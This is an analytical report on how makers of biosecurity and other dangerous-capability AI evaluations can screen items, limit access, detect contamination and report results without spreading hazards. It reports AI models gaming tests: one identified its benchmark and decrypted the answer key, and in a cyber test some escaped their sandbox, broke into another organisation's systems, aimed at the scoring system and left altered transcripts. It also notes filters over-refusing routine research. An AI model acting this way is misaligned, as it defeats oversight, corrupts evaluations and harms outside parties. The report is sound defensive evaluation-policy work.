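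| Procedure | Hazardous items missed | Harmless items removed | Items read by people, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen removes everything it flags, and nobody reads the test | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| One person reads only what the screen flags | 37 | about 10 | 280 |
| One person reads everything, and the screen's flags also remove items | 3 | about 276 | 2,000 |
| Three people read what the screen flags, and one person reads the rest | about 5 | about 113 | 2,560 |

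The second procedure misses more hazardous items than one person reading the whole test without software (37 against 30). It removes an item only if the screen flags it and the reviewer agrees, so a mistake by either can leave a hazardous item in the test. The fourth procedure uses the screen to decide which items deserve the most attention. It misses only two or three more hazardous items than three people who read everything, with less than half the reading, and it removes far fewer harmless items.

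On these figures, the screen alone would also do better than a single human reviewer, because it misses 10 hazardous items and the reviewer misses 30. But the 90% is an assumption. Nobody has measured the recall of an automated screen on the items of a real dangerous-capability evaluation, and doing so would be hard. *BioFirewall* points out that a screen with no false alarms on 100 harmless sequences could still have a false-positive rate of almost 3%. The same arithmetic applies to recall. If a screen caught all 122 of the biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld from WMDP, its true recall could still be as low as 97.6%, at 95% confidence. To show that recall is at least 99%, a test maker would need a screen that missed none of about 300 hazardous items, and that collection of items would be more dangerous than most of the tests it was meant to protect.

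An average recall figure would also hide the kind of gap BioTIER found, because a screen that catches 95% of hazardous items overall may miss every item on one theme.

An automated screen can reasonably remove items without human review if replacements are easy to produce and the test maker can accept losing some good questions. It should not clear items without human review. O'Brien and colleagues had to let their filter do so because nobody can read 400 million documents, but one person could review 2,000 test items in about a month at five minutes each.

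Software can also check decisions that people have already made. *CARF* (2026) describes a project in which a single human reviewer screened each of 5,263 scientific abstracts for relevance to a literature review. A language model then classified the abstracts without access to the reviewers' decisions. Its answer differed from the reviewer's in 11 of 14 cases where the researchers already knew the reviewer was wrong. These were only 14 ordinary errors in a harmless task, but they suggest that an item is worth a second look whenever the software and the reviewer disagree.

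If a test maker does not have enough people to read every item, the best fallback is to read the highest-ranked items and a random sample of the rest. The sample can reveal that a screen is bad, but finding no hazardous items in it does not prove that the screen is good. In the example, the screen leaves 1,720 items unflagged, 10 of them hazardous. A perfect reviewer who read 300 of these at random would have about a 15% chance of finding no hazardous items. For a reviewer who catches 70% of the hazardous items they read, the chance would be about 27%.

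## What checking item by item misses

Reviewers and automated screens usually judge one item at a time, and the published test could still be hazardous even if they judged every item correctly. Some hazards appear only when a reader puts several items together, and others are in attached files or in parts of the test that nobody screened. A test can also become more hazardous after publication if someone trains a model on it or better tools make an old item useful.

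### Compilation

Compilation, the gathering of scattered facts, can make separately harmless items hazardous as a whole. Imagine a long quiz about a museum that includes these three questions:

- When do the night guards change shift? (At 2 a.m.)
- Where do both shifts meet to sign the logbook? (In the basement office.)
- Why does the garden door have no alarm? (The wiring would damage its medieval frame.)

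A reviewer might approve each question separately and miss dangerous information that the questions reveal together. Similarly, a few harmless details about a household could together let a burglar work out that he should use the garden door at 2 a.m. Reviewers cannot check every combination, because 2,000 items form almost 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three.

US rules on official secrets offer a precedent. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone and that meets the usual standard for secrecy. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) adds that having a lot of information in one place is not enough unless the combination reveals something new and officials can explain the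 damage it could do.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so most private test makers do not have to follow it. It may apply to some official tests, since the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. Other test makers can still use the idea behind the rule by asking what someone would learn from a finished test as a whole that no single item teaches.

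*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on these secrecy rules, argues against classifying simple collections of public facts. An adversary can gather the same facts, so classifying the collection costs money and makes the classification system less credible. If the complete picture needs protection, officials should have classified at least one of the pieces. The chapter describes a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves it unclear what the rule should be for 23 silos, or for 499.

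One remedy, then, is to remove a piece that the others depend on. In the museum quiz, dropping the question about the garden door would probably be enough. The three tasks in ABC-Bench correspond to steps on one possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. Liu and colleagues left out the prompt for the most sensitive task to reduce attention hazard, but the omission also leaves a gap in the route.

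The chapter treats a collection differently if experts used their judgement to choose its pieces, because their choice is itself new information and may need protection. A dangerous-capability evaluation is such a collection, because specialists chose its items.

The chapter describes a 1978 case in which the US government refused to release a list of the titles of national security studies, including unclassified ones. The government argued that foreign analysts could learn from the full list which issues worried the United States and how it reacted to events. The court let the government withhold the list, but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. A test maker could similarly shuffle the items and remove any labels that link them to stages of an attack. This would protect less than it did in 1978, because a chatbot could probably sort the items again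 in a few minutes.

Good test design can increase the risk from compiling test items. Liu and colleagues recommend that a test's tasks match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the results together show whether a model could complete it. Ackerman and colleagues similarly argue that a model that answers only a quarter of the questions may still be dangerous if those answers together give fairly complete instructions for one task. They therefore arranged their bacterial benchmark in five levels, from broad stages of an attack down to the exact wording of each prompt. Tests designed this way measure danger better than unrelated questions do, but their questions, taken together, are also closer to a plan.

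People also disagree about whether saving someone effort is a hazard. The classification chapter rejects the idea that a collection should be secret just because it took a lot of work to compile. Ackerman and colleagues count it as uplift if a model quickly gives an answer that would otherwise take hours to piece together. Their view seems more appropriate for AI tests, because a few hours of searching would hardly hinder a government, but an amateur may give up or miss something important.

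The most practical check is for one reviewer to read all the items about the same step together, as a single document. That reviewer should also look at related tests already public, since a new set may fill the gaps in an old one. The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from government secrets and reasoning about test design rather than from a case of an attacker assembling a plan from published test items.

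### Concealed context

An item has concealed context if its wording is harmless but the hazard comes from something else, such as an attached file. For example, if sourdough were the hazard, "Adjust the attached recipe to make forty loaves" would seem harmless until a reviewer opened the file and saw that the recipe was for sourdough.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice hazards of this kind. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research, and many of these tasks contain alarming words such as "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional requests that sound ordinary but have a hazard hidden in the attached data. One asks for standard advice on producing a protein, and only the sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic. One routine task names a snake toxin but asks for molecules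 that bind to it, which resembles work on antivenom.

The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each a model plus the software that lets it open files and use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than those with a concealed hazard. Most refusals came from the companies' outside filters.

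Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 is a perfect linear relationship). Wintermute and colleagues think this is because the surface wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because a generally cautious company would refuse more of both whatever triggered its filters. Stronger evidence is that legitimate tasks with alarming words drew more refusals than dangerous tasks without them. The routine tasks are not perfectly safe, though, and a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse some of them.

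In a second version, the agents had to judge whether to accept each task instead of carrying it out, which is much closer to what an automated screen does. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the tasks with a concealed hazard, compared with 13% when the tasks were given as ordinary requests. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs, but they suggest that telling a model to look for hazards may not help much.

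Models can sometimes detect a harmful purpose behind innocent wording. Liu and colleagues wrote their screening-evasion prompt to hide its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, never refused. The newer models may have inferred the purpose from the text of the prompt, which is easier than finding a hazard in a data file.

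A screen that reads only the wording of test items would probably make both mistakes that Wintermute and colleagues found. It would flag many useful items near the boundary and clear items whose hazard is in an attachment. BioTIER's blind spot was one theme, but hazards in attachments could be missed in any subject. Placeholders can also hide hazards. In one version of the bacterial benchmark, "[Bacteria X]" replaces every species name, so checking names against a list of dangerous bacteria would flag nothing, although a user would only have to fill in the name.

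Reviewers should therefore check each item in the form in which a model will receive it, with files open and placeholders filled in. The item's writer could also add a plain description of each file's contents, which reviewers and software would check along with the question. The failure is well demonstrated for the safeguards on AI models. The claim that screens for test items would fail in the same way is an inference, though a screen that never opens an attachment cannot find a hazard inside it.

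### Answer keys, rubrics and transcripts

Even a thorough review of the questions may leave out the answer key, scoring rubric, source list, images, code and transcripts. In the sourdough test, reviewers might approve "Why did my loaf come out flat?" without seeing the rubric, which lists eight causes in the order a baker should check them.

Research on automated grading helps explain why rubrics contain so much. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, their automated grader scored the answers about as well as human experts when it used the researchers' rubrics. In another study, RAND found that giving automated graders a rubric reduced their error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

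A specialist can mark an answer from memory, but an automated grader works much better when the specialist's knowledge is written down. Persaud and colleagues say they still need to address problems in rubric design, including the sequence of steps. A rubric that specified the right order would be better for grading, but it would also be closer to a set of instructions.

AI companies write rubrics for much more sensitive subjects than common laboratory techniques. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and the company adjusted the rubric after feedback from a biosecurity expert. Each correction presumably made the rubric a more accurate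 guide to a good answer.

A rubric could supply the kind of information that the bacterial benchmark's trial found missing from a chatbot's answers, so withholding a rubric may protect more than withholding a multiple-choice answer key.

Transcripts can contain hazards that nobody could predict from the questions. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. According to Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026), the chatbot offered tactical ideas that Relman had not thought to ask for. A reviewer could have approved all of Relman's questions without learning of these ideas. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Esvelt shared some chatbot conversations but felt that others contained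 information too dangerous to share.

Records of AI agents need a separate review because they may include the contents of files as well as the conversation. A record could therefore disclose a file that the test maker had meant to withhold. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the software recorded every tool the agent used and every output it received. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* directs readers to interactive records of the project's runs. Such records help outsiders check the results.

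Even results can help an attacker choose a model. Ackerman and colleagues did not name the model in their trial because it had refused only about 8% of the prompts. They also did not list the 124 prompts whose answers exceeded their more cautious risk threshold. Anyone with both the list and the model's name would know which questions to ask and which model to ask.

Working documents can be hazardous too. O'Brien and colleagues blacked out biothreat details in the prompts they published, including the prompts they had used to generate test questions with a language model. The Department of Defense may restrict access even to an unclassified guide on what to classify, because the gathered information could show which details are critical. A source list shows readers which papers experts found useful, and a scoring program may contain the answers in its code. A text screen will also miss anything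 that appears only in a photograph.

One remedy is to decide separately whether to share each part of a record. *BioDisclose* has fields for where an item came from, what it asks, which details would be critical and how the model's answer scored. It redacts sensitive content but keeps identifiers, outcome labels and harmless background, so other researchers can repeat the statistical analysis. Somebody still has to check the remaining fields together, because thousands of labels that look harmless individually may form a list of experts' priorities.

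### Reuse for training

Someone may use a published test to teach a model the ability it was meant to measure. Suppose the sourdough test comes with a program that simulates an oven and scores each recipe. A developer could have a model write thousands of recipes, adjusting the model after each batch to make high-scoring recipes more likely. This method, reinforcement learning, does not require anyone to supply a correct recipe. After enough training, the model might write better recipes than the people who wrote the test could.

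The features that make a test reliable also make it suitable for this kind of training. Liu and colleagues recommend scoring by software instead of human judgement, and designing tests that can run many times quickly. ABC-Bench also gives partial credit for each requirement an answer meets, so a model trained on it could learn from improvements long before it succeeds completely. The scoring program for such a test may therefore need more protection than the prompt, which a competent developer could often rewrite.

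Researchers have already used a published test as training data. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs (2026)* describes training on SafeSci-Bio, a dataset for evaluating biological risk, and keeping 100 of its examples for testing. This shows that evaluation sets get reused for training, but not that anyone has used one to make a model more dangerous.

Developers could still train models on Ackerman and colleagues' bacterial prompts, although the paper says this is impossible because the correct answers are not available online. A developer could get answers from another model or use an automated grader to score new ones. RAND's results suggest that such a grader would be much less accurate without a good rubric, so leaving out the answers does make training harder.

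The same prompts can also make a model safer. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* says that better benchmarks could guide training to reduce risks before release. Ackerman and colleagues suggest prioritizing their 124 riskiest prompts in further training. A developer can train a model to refuse a prompt or to answer it well, depending on which response the training rewards. Either way, the model's later score on those prompts will be a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

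Test makers can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find a dataset and exclude it from training. This prevents accidental training on the test but doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on it. A stronger remedy is to publish only a few examples and keep the scoring program private. The test maker could score answers from outsiders, limit how many times they submit, and return only an overall mark. This would make the test less convenient for honest researchers, but it would also leave far less for a model to learn from.

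### Change over time

An item can become more hazardous even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a baking test gives the best settings for an industrial proving machine that only three factories own. Reviewers approve the item because no secret baker could use the settings. Five years later, a shop sells a small version of the machine for $50, and secret bakers can now use the settings, which are still online.

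Something similar may be happening with biological software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialised biology programs. The agents managed the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The study does not show that they can design a weapon. But a test item that explains which program suits a task is more useful to a reader who can have an AI agent run the program.

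An old test item may stop being useful for measurement while any hazard in it remains. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer very informative about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Test makers will want to replace old items with harder, more realistic ones, so a review that was strict enough for the first version of a test may be too lenient for the next.

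An item can also become less dangerous over time. If every public chatbot already answers an old question correctly, publishing the answer adds very little. New vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could also make an item safer. Reviewers should therefore recheck withheld items, because some may now be safe to release.

US secrecy rules are designed mainly for information that becomes less sensitive with age. Under the 2009 order, most classified information gets a release date, normally within ten years and at most 25. The Department of Defense reviews its classification guides at least every five years. Five years between reviews is too long for AI tests. WMDP came out less than three years ago, and AI agents can already do laboratory planning that few people would have trusted to a chatbot then.

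Officials can sometimes make released information secret again, but only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. A test maker can seldom do this after posting a file online. If the test maker takes the file down, anyone who saved a copy may learn which items have become dangerous.

A reviewer should judge an item by the tools readers may have in a few years as well as those they have now. One way is to assume that software can already do every other step of the task, and ask whether the item would supply the missing one. If it would, the test maker can keep the item private at first and set a date to reconsider. The evidence so far shows AI agents learning to do more of the work around such an item, but it includes no case where an attacker found a use for a published item that reviewers had rightly judged harmless at the time.

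## Ways of restricting access

A test maker who does not publish everything must choose who may see the rest and on what terms. The table lists six arrangements, from most open to most private. Gated access means the owner releases material only to approved applicants.

| Arrangement | Who can check the items | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Neither misuse nor contamination | People copy the items, and developers train on them, perhaps by accident |
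| Open release with a canary string | Anyone | Accidental training by developers who look for the string | Someone copies the items without the string, or a developer ignores it |
| Sample items only | Anyone can check the samples, but only the owner can check the rest | Copying of the unpublished items, and training on them | The samples may be unrepresentative, or may help someone write similar items |
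| Gated access | Approved applicants | Casual copying by strangers | Recipients share files or passwords, vetting misses a dishonest applicant, or a developer trains on the items |
| The owner runs the test for others | The owner, though others see how different models score | Outsiders keeping a copy of the whole test | The company whose model takes the test records the questions |
| Full privacy | The owner's staff and advisers | Most copying | An insider leaks the items, a thief steals them, or nobody notices that they are poor |

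Open release makes mistakes easier to find. The WMDP project's notes, reproduced by the research software index Ecosyste.ms, record corrections within two months of publication. In March 2024 the project fixed an error in how it had shuffled the answer options for the cybersecurity questions, after a tip from Timothée Chauvin, who was not an author of the paper. In April it removed some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, and thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

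Researchers also keep using a public test for years. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with the one Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP. The new method left two small models with less of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

If the owner publishes ten sample items, anyone can see them, but qualified researchers see more when the owner shares the whole test on request. Publishing samples is therefore not always more open than gating. Some owners do both.

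Gated access protects a test less well as more people receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the test, carelessly or on purpose. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak within a year is about 1%. With fifty organisations of ten people each, it is about 39%. An owner might therefore approve a good applicant but still ask how many colleagues will have the file.

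A test's owner can run it for others instead of handing over the file, but the questions still have to reach the model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record every question. A contract can forbid this, though the owner may be unable to tell whether the developer complies. Openly downloadable models avoid this problem because owners can run them on their own computers.

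### Secrecy against misuse and secrecy against contamination

To prevent misuse, a test maker has to protect only the hazardous material, such as sensitive items, detailed rubrics and some transcripts, but preventing contamination requires protecting every scored item and its answer, even if they are harmless.

The recipients most likely to misuse a test also differ from those most likely to contaminate it. An established AI company is among the safer recipients of a hazardous question, since it has little reason to build a weapon and much to lose from a leak. But it is also one of the most likely sources of contamination, because the question could end up in its models' training data. Giving a test only to AI companies may therefore help a lot to prevent misuse while doing very little to keep the scores accurate.

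A test maker can stop guarding against contamination once it retires a test, but a hazardous rubric may need protection for decades afterward. The owner of a retired test could publish the harmless items for others to study and keep the rest secret.

When contamination lets a model memorise the answers to a test of dangerous capabilities, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. A developer who has the prompts of a refusal test can cause a worse error by training a model on them, which makes it look safe. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers access to BioTIER creates this risk.

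### Canary strings

A canary string helps developers exclude a test from their training data, and it can also help detect contamination afterwards. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test or something published with it.

*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary string keeps a test out of training data only if developers know about the string and filter for it. Even a developer who filters for it will miss a question that someone has quoted in a forum post without the string.

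*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, shows how a maintainer can look for a canary in a model's output. Software first searches for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a window along the text and measures how similar each stretch is to the string:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

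The string has 28 characters, so a version of the same length with three wrong characters would score 1 − 3/28, or about 0.89. Scoring this way detects a model that has memorized the string imperfectly.

The project included the same string in its public files and in every item of its private set. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the project takes this as a sign that the private items have leaked. But a developer that trains on billions of web pages can seldom show that the public files were not among them. A second string that appeared only in the private set would give much clearer evidence of a leak.

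A model's failure to reproduce a string is weak evidence that it never saw the string, since models forget most of what they read. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tests a less fragile marker. A language model rewords the test questions, leaving a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a statistical test checks whether another model has learned the pattern. The researchers trained models with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words), deliberately including the marked questions. Several Llama-3 models scored about the same on a reworded set of school science questions as on the original, so the rewording had not spoiled the test. For hazardous subjects, reviewers would have to check the reworded questions again.

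None of these markers prevents misuse. A person can still read an item that contains a canary string, and could search for the string to find copies.

### Encryption

Test makers sometimes encrypt a public test and publish the password beside it. The WMDP project, for example, offers copies of its questions as password-protected archives, with the passwords next to the download links. This does not stop an attacker, who can simply use the password, but programs that collect web pages for training will usually skip encrypted files. In WMDP's case the protection is slight, because the questions are also online in readable form.

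AI agents have weakened even this limited protection. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the answers with a publicly available key. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records the case in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

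The known effect on the scores was small. Anthropic lowered the model's best result for a single agent from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For a team of agents, the check found eleven such answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, the agents still got eight of them right. But the effect could be larger on a test shorter than BrowseComp, which has more than a thousand questions. Three wrongly credited answers on a 100-question biology test would raise the score by three percentage points.

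Encryption with a secret key is much stronger, but it is a form of gated access, because its safety depends on who holds the key and what they do after opening the file.

### Held-out sets

A held-out set avoids these problems because it never goes online. It can also show whether developers have trained a model on the released items, since such a model should score higher on those than on the held-out ones. Marshall and colleagues kept a held-out set for this purpose while developing BioTIER, but they have not yet reported a comparison.

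Such a comparison can miss a moderate effect. If a test has 400 released prompts and 100 held-out ones, and a model refuses about half of each, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two sets also have to be equally hard, so the 122 WMDP questions would be unsuitable if their greater sensitivity made them harder. Each use of the held-out set on a company's computers gives the company a chance to record it, so the owner should use it sparingly.

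Holding items back also does less against contamination than people often assume. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which a model can reach an answer without the ability that a test claims to measure. In the sourdough test, they would look like this:

- **Direct:** the training data contains the question, either word for word or reworded.
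- **Derivative:** the training data contains the baking manual from which an expert wrote the question.
- **Temporal:** the question asks which of two new yeasts will win a trial, but the result came out before the model's training ended.
- **Distributional:** the model has seen thousands of puzzles with the same structure and has learned the pattern.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, on the web or in a file that someone left in the test environment.

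A held-out set prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test built from public documents is contaminated from the start if models have already been trained on those documents.

Whether a model has read the source of a test's questions matters less for some dangerous-capability evaluations than for others. WMDP bases its biology questions on published papers, and a model may answer correctly because it has read them. That is hardly a fault, because WMDP is supposed to measure what a model knows. It would be a more serious problem for a test of troubleshooting, in which a model is supposed to work out why an experiment failed.

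Acquired contamination can also defeat a test that runs in isolation. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a test of cyberattack skills escaped their closed environment and broke into another organisation's systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. According to OpenAI's first account, the break-in reached an answer key. Independent investigators found that the models had aimed at the scoring system. In both accounts, the models also obtained the answers by another route during the test. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so the tester could not have relied on them to show what had happened. The incident is a reason to keep the answer key on a separate machine, although a single case does not establish how often this occurs.

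### What five projects released

The projects below all test hazardous knowledge or behaviour, but they made very different choices.

| Material | Who can get it | Condition or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP: 3,668 questions | Anyone | The project wants outsiders to be able to measure and reduce hazardous knowledge |
| WMDP: biology papers behind the questions | People who fill in a request form | Recipients may not pass them on beyond their listed collaborators |
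| WMDP: 122 sensitive biology questions | Nobody outside the project | Reviewers judged them especially hazardous |
| SciHazard: 3,000 questions and the scoring code | Anyone | The project wants others to be able to repeat its results |
| ABC-Bench: three task prompts | Anyone can read two of them | The paper omits the third "for safety reasons" |
| BioSecBench-Refusal: 107 tasks | Anyone can read two of them | Restricted access is "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice" |
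| BioTIER: 542 prompts | Organisations with a record in AI safety research | Requests must be reasonable |

WMDP's biology questions are open to all, but access to the collection of papers they are based on is restricted, even though the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. The collection is more useful than the questions for teaching a model. Li and colleagues built it so that researchers could remove the knowledge in these papers from a model, but someone else could use it to put the knowledge back. It also saves an attacker the work of finding the relevant papers. The *WMDP Benchmark* page from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists about 24,500 entries in the collection.

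ABC-Bench gives the fullest explanation of the decision to publish. Liu and colleagues accept that publishing any test of dual-use abilities can draw attention to those abilities. They argue that they reduced this risk by omitting the prompt about evading DNA-order screening, testing abilities already documented in the public literature, and measuring what models can do instead of offering new help. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, partly because major AI companies already use the test before releasing models.

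The screening task has no published protocol, according to the paper's results section, so the argument from public literature supports printing only the other two prompts. The paper describes the aim, tools and scoring criteria of the omitted task, so leaving out its prompt protects the wording and any useful hints in it but does little to reduce attention hazard. Use by AI companies is a good reason to have the test but a weaker reason to publish its prompts, because Liu and colleagues could have given them to the companies privately.

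### Hazard or custom

The level of hazard explains which material each project withheld better than it explains why the projects restricted access in different ways. Li and colleagues held back the questions that worried their reviewers most, and Liu and colleagues omitted only the prompt for their most sensitive task.

Differences between projects are harder to explain. Li, Xiong and colleagues published all of SciHazard's harmful questions, including those about controlled substances. They also published the scoring code, which uses a language model to write a ten-item checklist of what a working answer to each question needs. BioSecBench-Refusal withholds 60 of its 61 routine tasks, which Wintermute and colleagues adapted from published research. The case for secrecy is stronger for its other tasks, because each shows how to hide a dangerous request inside an ordinary one. BioTIER's 144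 harmless prompts, which any model should answer, are available only on the same terms as its 249 most dangerous ones.

Contamination could justify withholding harmless prompts, since a developer could train a model to answer those exact prompts. Neither project gives this reason for its terms. Wintermute and colleagues cite only accepted practice, but judging by the table, biosecurity researchers have not agreed on a practice.

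Professional habits probably explain some of the difference in access. AI researchers usually publish their datasets so that others can repeat the work, and AI research organisations led WMDP and SciHazard. Biosecurity and biotechnology groups produced the three more restricted tests. But the tests also have different purposes. Researchers who study unlearning need questions that everyone can use, whereas training a model on a refusal test can easily spoil the test. Five projects are too few to separate the effects of habit and purpose, and the groups overlap, since SecureBio helped to write WMDP and also produced two of the more restricted tests.

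### Who counts as a trusted requester

SecureBio's request form for the WMDP biology papers starts with fields for the applicant's name, email address, institutional affiliations, collaborators and, for academics, the head of the research group. Applicants with no affiliation can enter "N/A". SecureBio tells applicants to send an email if the papers have not arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a background check. Such light screening may be reasonable for a collection of published papers. SecureBio gets a record of who has the collection and a promise from applicants not to share it further, but a patient attacker could probably still obtain the papers.

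BioTIER is stricter, requiring a record in AI safety research. Such a record is hard to fake, and an organisation that has one would damage its reputation by leaking the prompts. But the record is better evidence about the organisation's past than about the employee who will open the file.

Companies also vet people who want to use AI for sensitive biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) calls this managed access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks about the organisation and what it plans to do. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, which covers restricted keywords and sequences on a biology research platform, warns that a review may take up to 30 days. Asking about the planned use helps the reviewer check whether the request fits it. For example, a group that says it wants to compare refusal rates doesn't need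 an answer key.

Marshall and colleagues list the difficulties of giving verified scientists fuller answers from AI models, and most of these difficulties also apply to sharing tests. Approved users may share their login details, impostors may pose as scientists, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. Verifying people's intentions is also much harder than verifying their identities. A test's owner can limit shared logins by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, which lets the owner trace a leak to its source. An application form can't do much to prevent misuse by someone who applies honestly and later changes their mind.

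The main objection to gating is that it favours established groups. A new organisation may need a record in AI safety to get access to a test, but need access to build that record. BioTIER's wording refers to organisations, which seems to exclude independent researchers. Universities in countries with few AI safety groups face the same problem. The AI companies whose models are under test will usually qualify, although they have the strongest interest in a good result.

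The people best placed to find faults in a test are often its critics, and a phrase like "reasonable request" would also let the test's owner turn them away without explanation. There is no evidence that SecureBio or any other owner in the table has done this. But scientists have made similar complaints about the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees decide who may use certain human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that decisions can take months and are very hard to appeal, and that some applicants thought the committees were blocking research that committee members disliked.

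The objection is a reason for owners to consider other kinds of evidence, but not to accept everyone, because looser requirements for newcomers would also make access easier for impostors. A newcomer could apply jointly with an established group, or send in analysis code for the owner to run on the private items. The owner could also publish its criteria and the number of applications it refuses without revealing anything hazardous.

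### Biosecurity Data Levels as a model

Most projects in the table use a single gate or none. Bloomfield and colleagues instead propose sorting biological data that could train dangerous AI models into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each successive level.

| Level | Data it covers | Who gets access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Anyone | Monitoring is optional |
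| 1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect complex organisms, from fungi to humans | Users under managed access | Access logs and limits on download volume |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | People with verified identities | Hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | People with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment and decoy records |
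| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | People who pass screening in advance | Facial recognition and a full record of the data's origin |

At the upper levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that pass a safety check. OpenSAFELY in England works this way for health records. A test owner could similarly run a developer's model on a secure computer and release only the scores. Hardware-protected computing, which hides data even from a system's administrators, might also stop a developer from recording the questions, but it is expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider parts of the problem unsolved.

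The levels themselves would not transfer well to tests, because they rank data by what an AI model could learn from it. A person might learn almost nothing from a large set of measurements that is valuable for training. A single test item adds very little to a model's training but may give a person the one detail they lacked. A scoring program for an agentic task is more useful for training, since a developer could use it to train a model repeatedly.

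A test maker could still borrow the idea of matching controls to hazard. SecureBio, for instance, could use BioTIER's three sets to decide who may see which prompts. It might give verified biologists the prompts about dual-use research and show the most dangerous ones only to a few specialists. It could also publish some of the harmless prompts and keep the rest of that set private for scoring, to guard against contamination.

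Bloomfield and colleagues would also give applicants a guaranteed deadline and a right of appeal, and lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. A test owner could easily adopt deadlines and appeals. Secure computing on the scale needed to run large AI models would be harder to provide, and Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can take part. Their proposal covers only newly created data, because controls at any level have little effect on material that is already freely available.

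## Reporting results when the test stays private

Few people who read a developer's safety claims will qualify for gated access to the tests behind them. The rest have to rely on the model report (or system card), which developers usually publish with a new model. In 2025 an industry body and a group of researchers each proposed ways for developers to report more without publishing the test questions.

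### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the information from a biology test by who should see it.

- **Public:** the research question, the general field, an outline of the method, the kind of people who took part, the models tested, example tasks, how the testers analysed the results, the main findings and the study's limitations. Results on public tests also belong here, in full.
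- **Trusted networks:** complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques that testers used to improve the model's performance. These networks include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to make it better at biology tests, and private question sets. Only people who need this information to act on it should get it, such as the developer, the evaluator or national security officials.

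The outline of a question-based test should include one example question, with hazardous details such as a virus's name removed.

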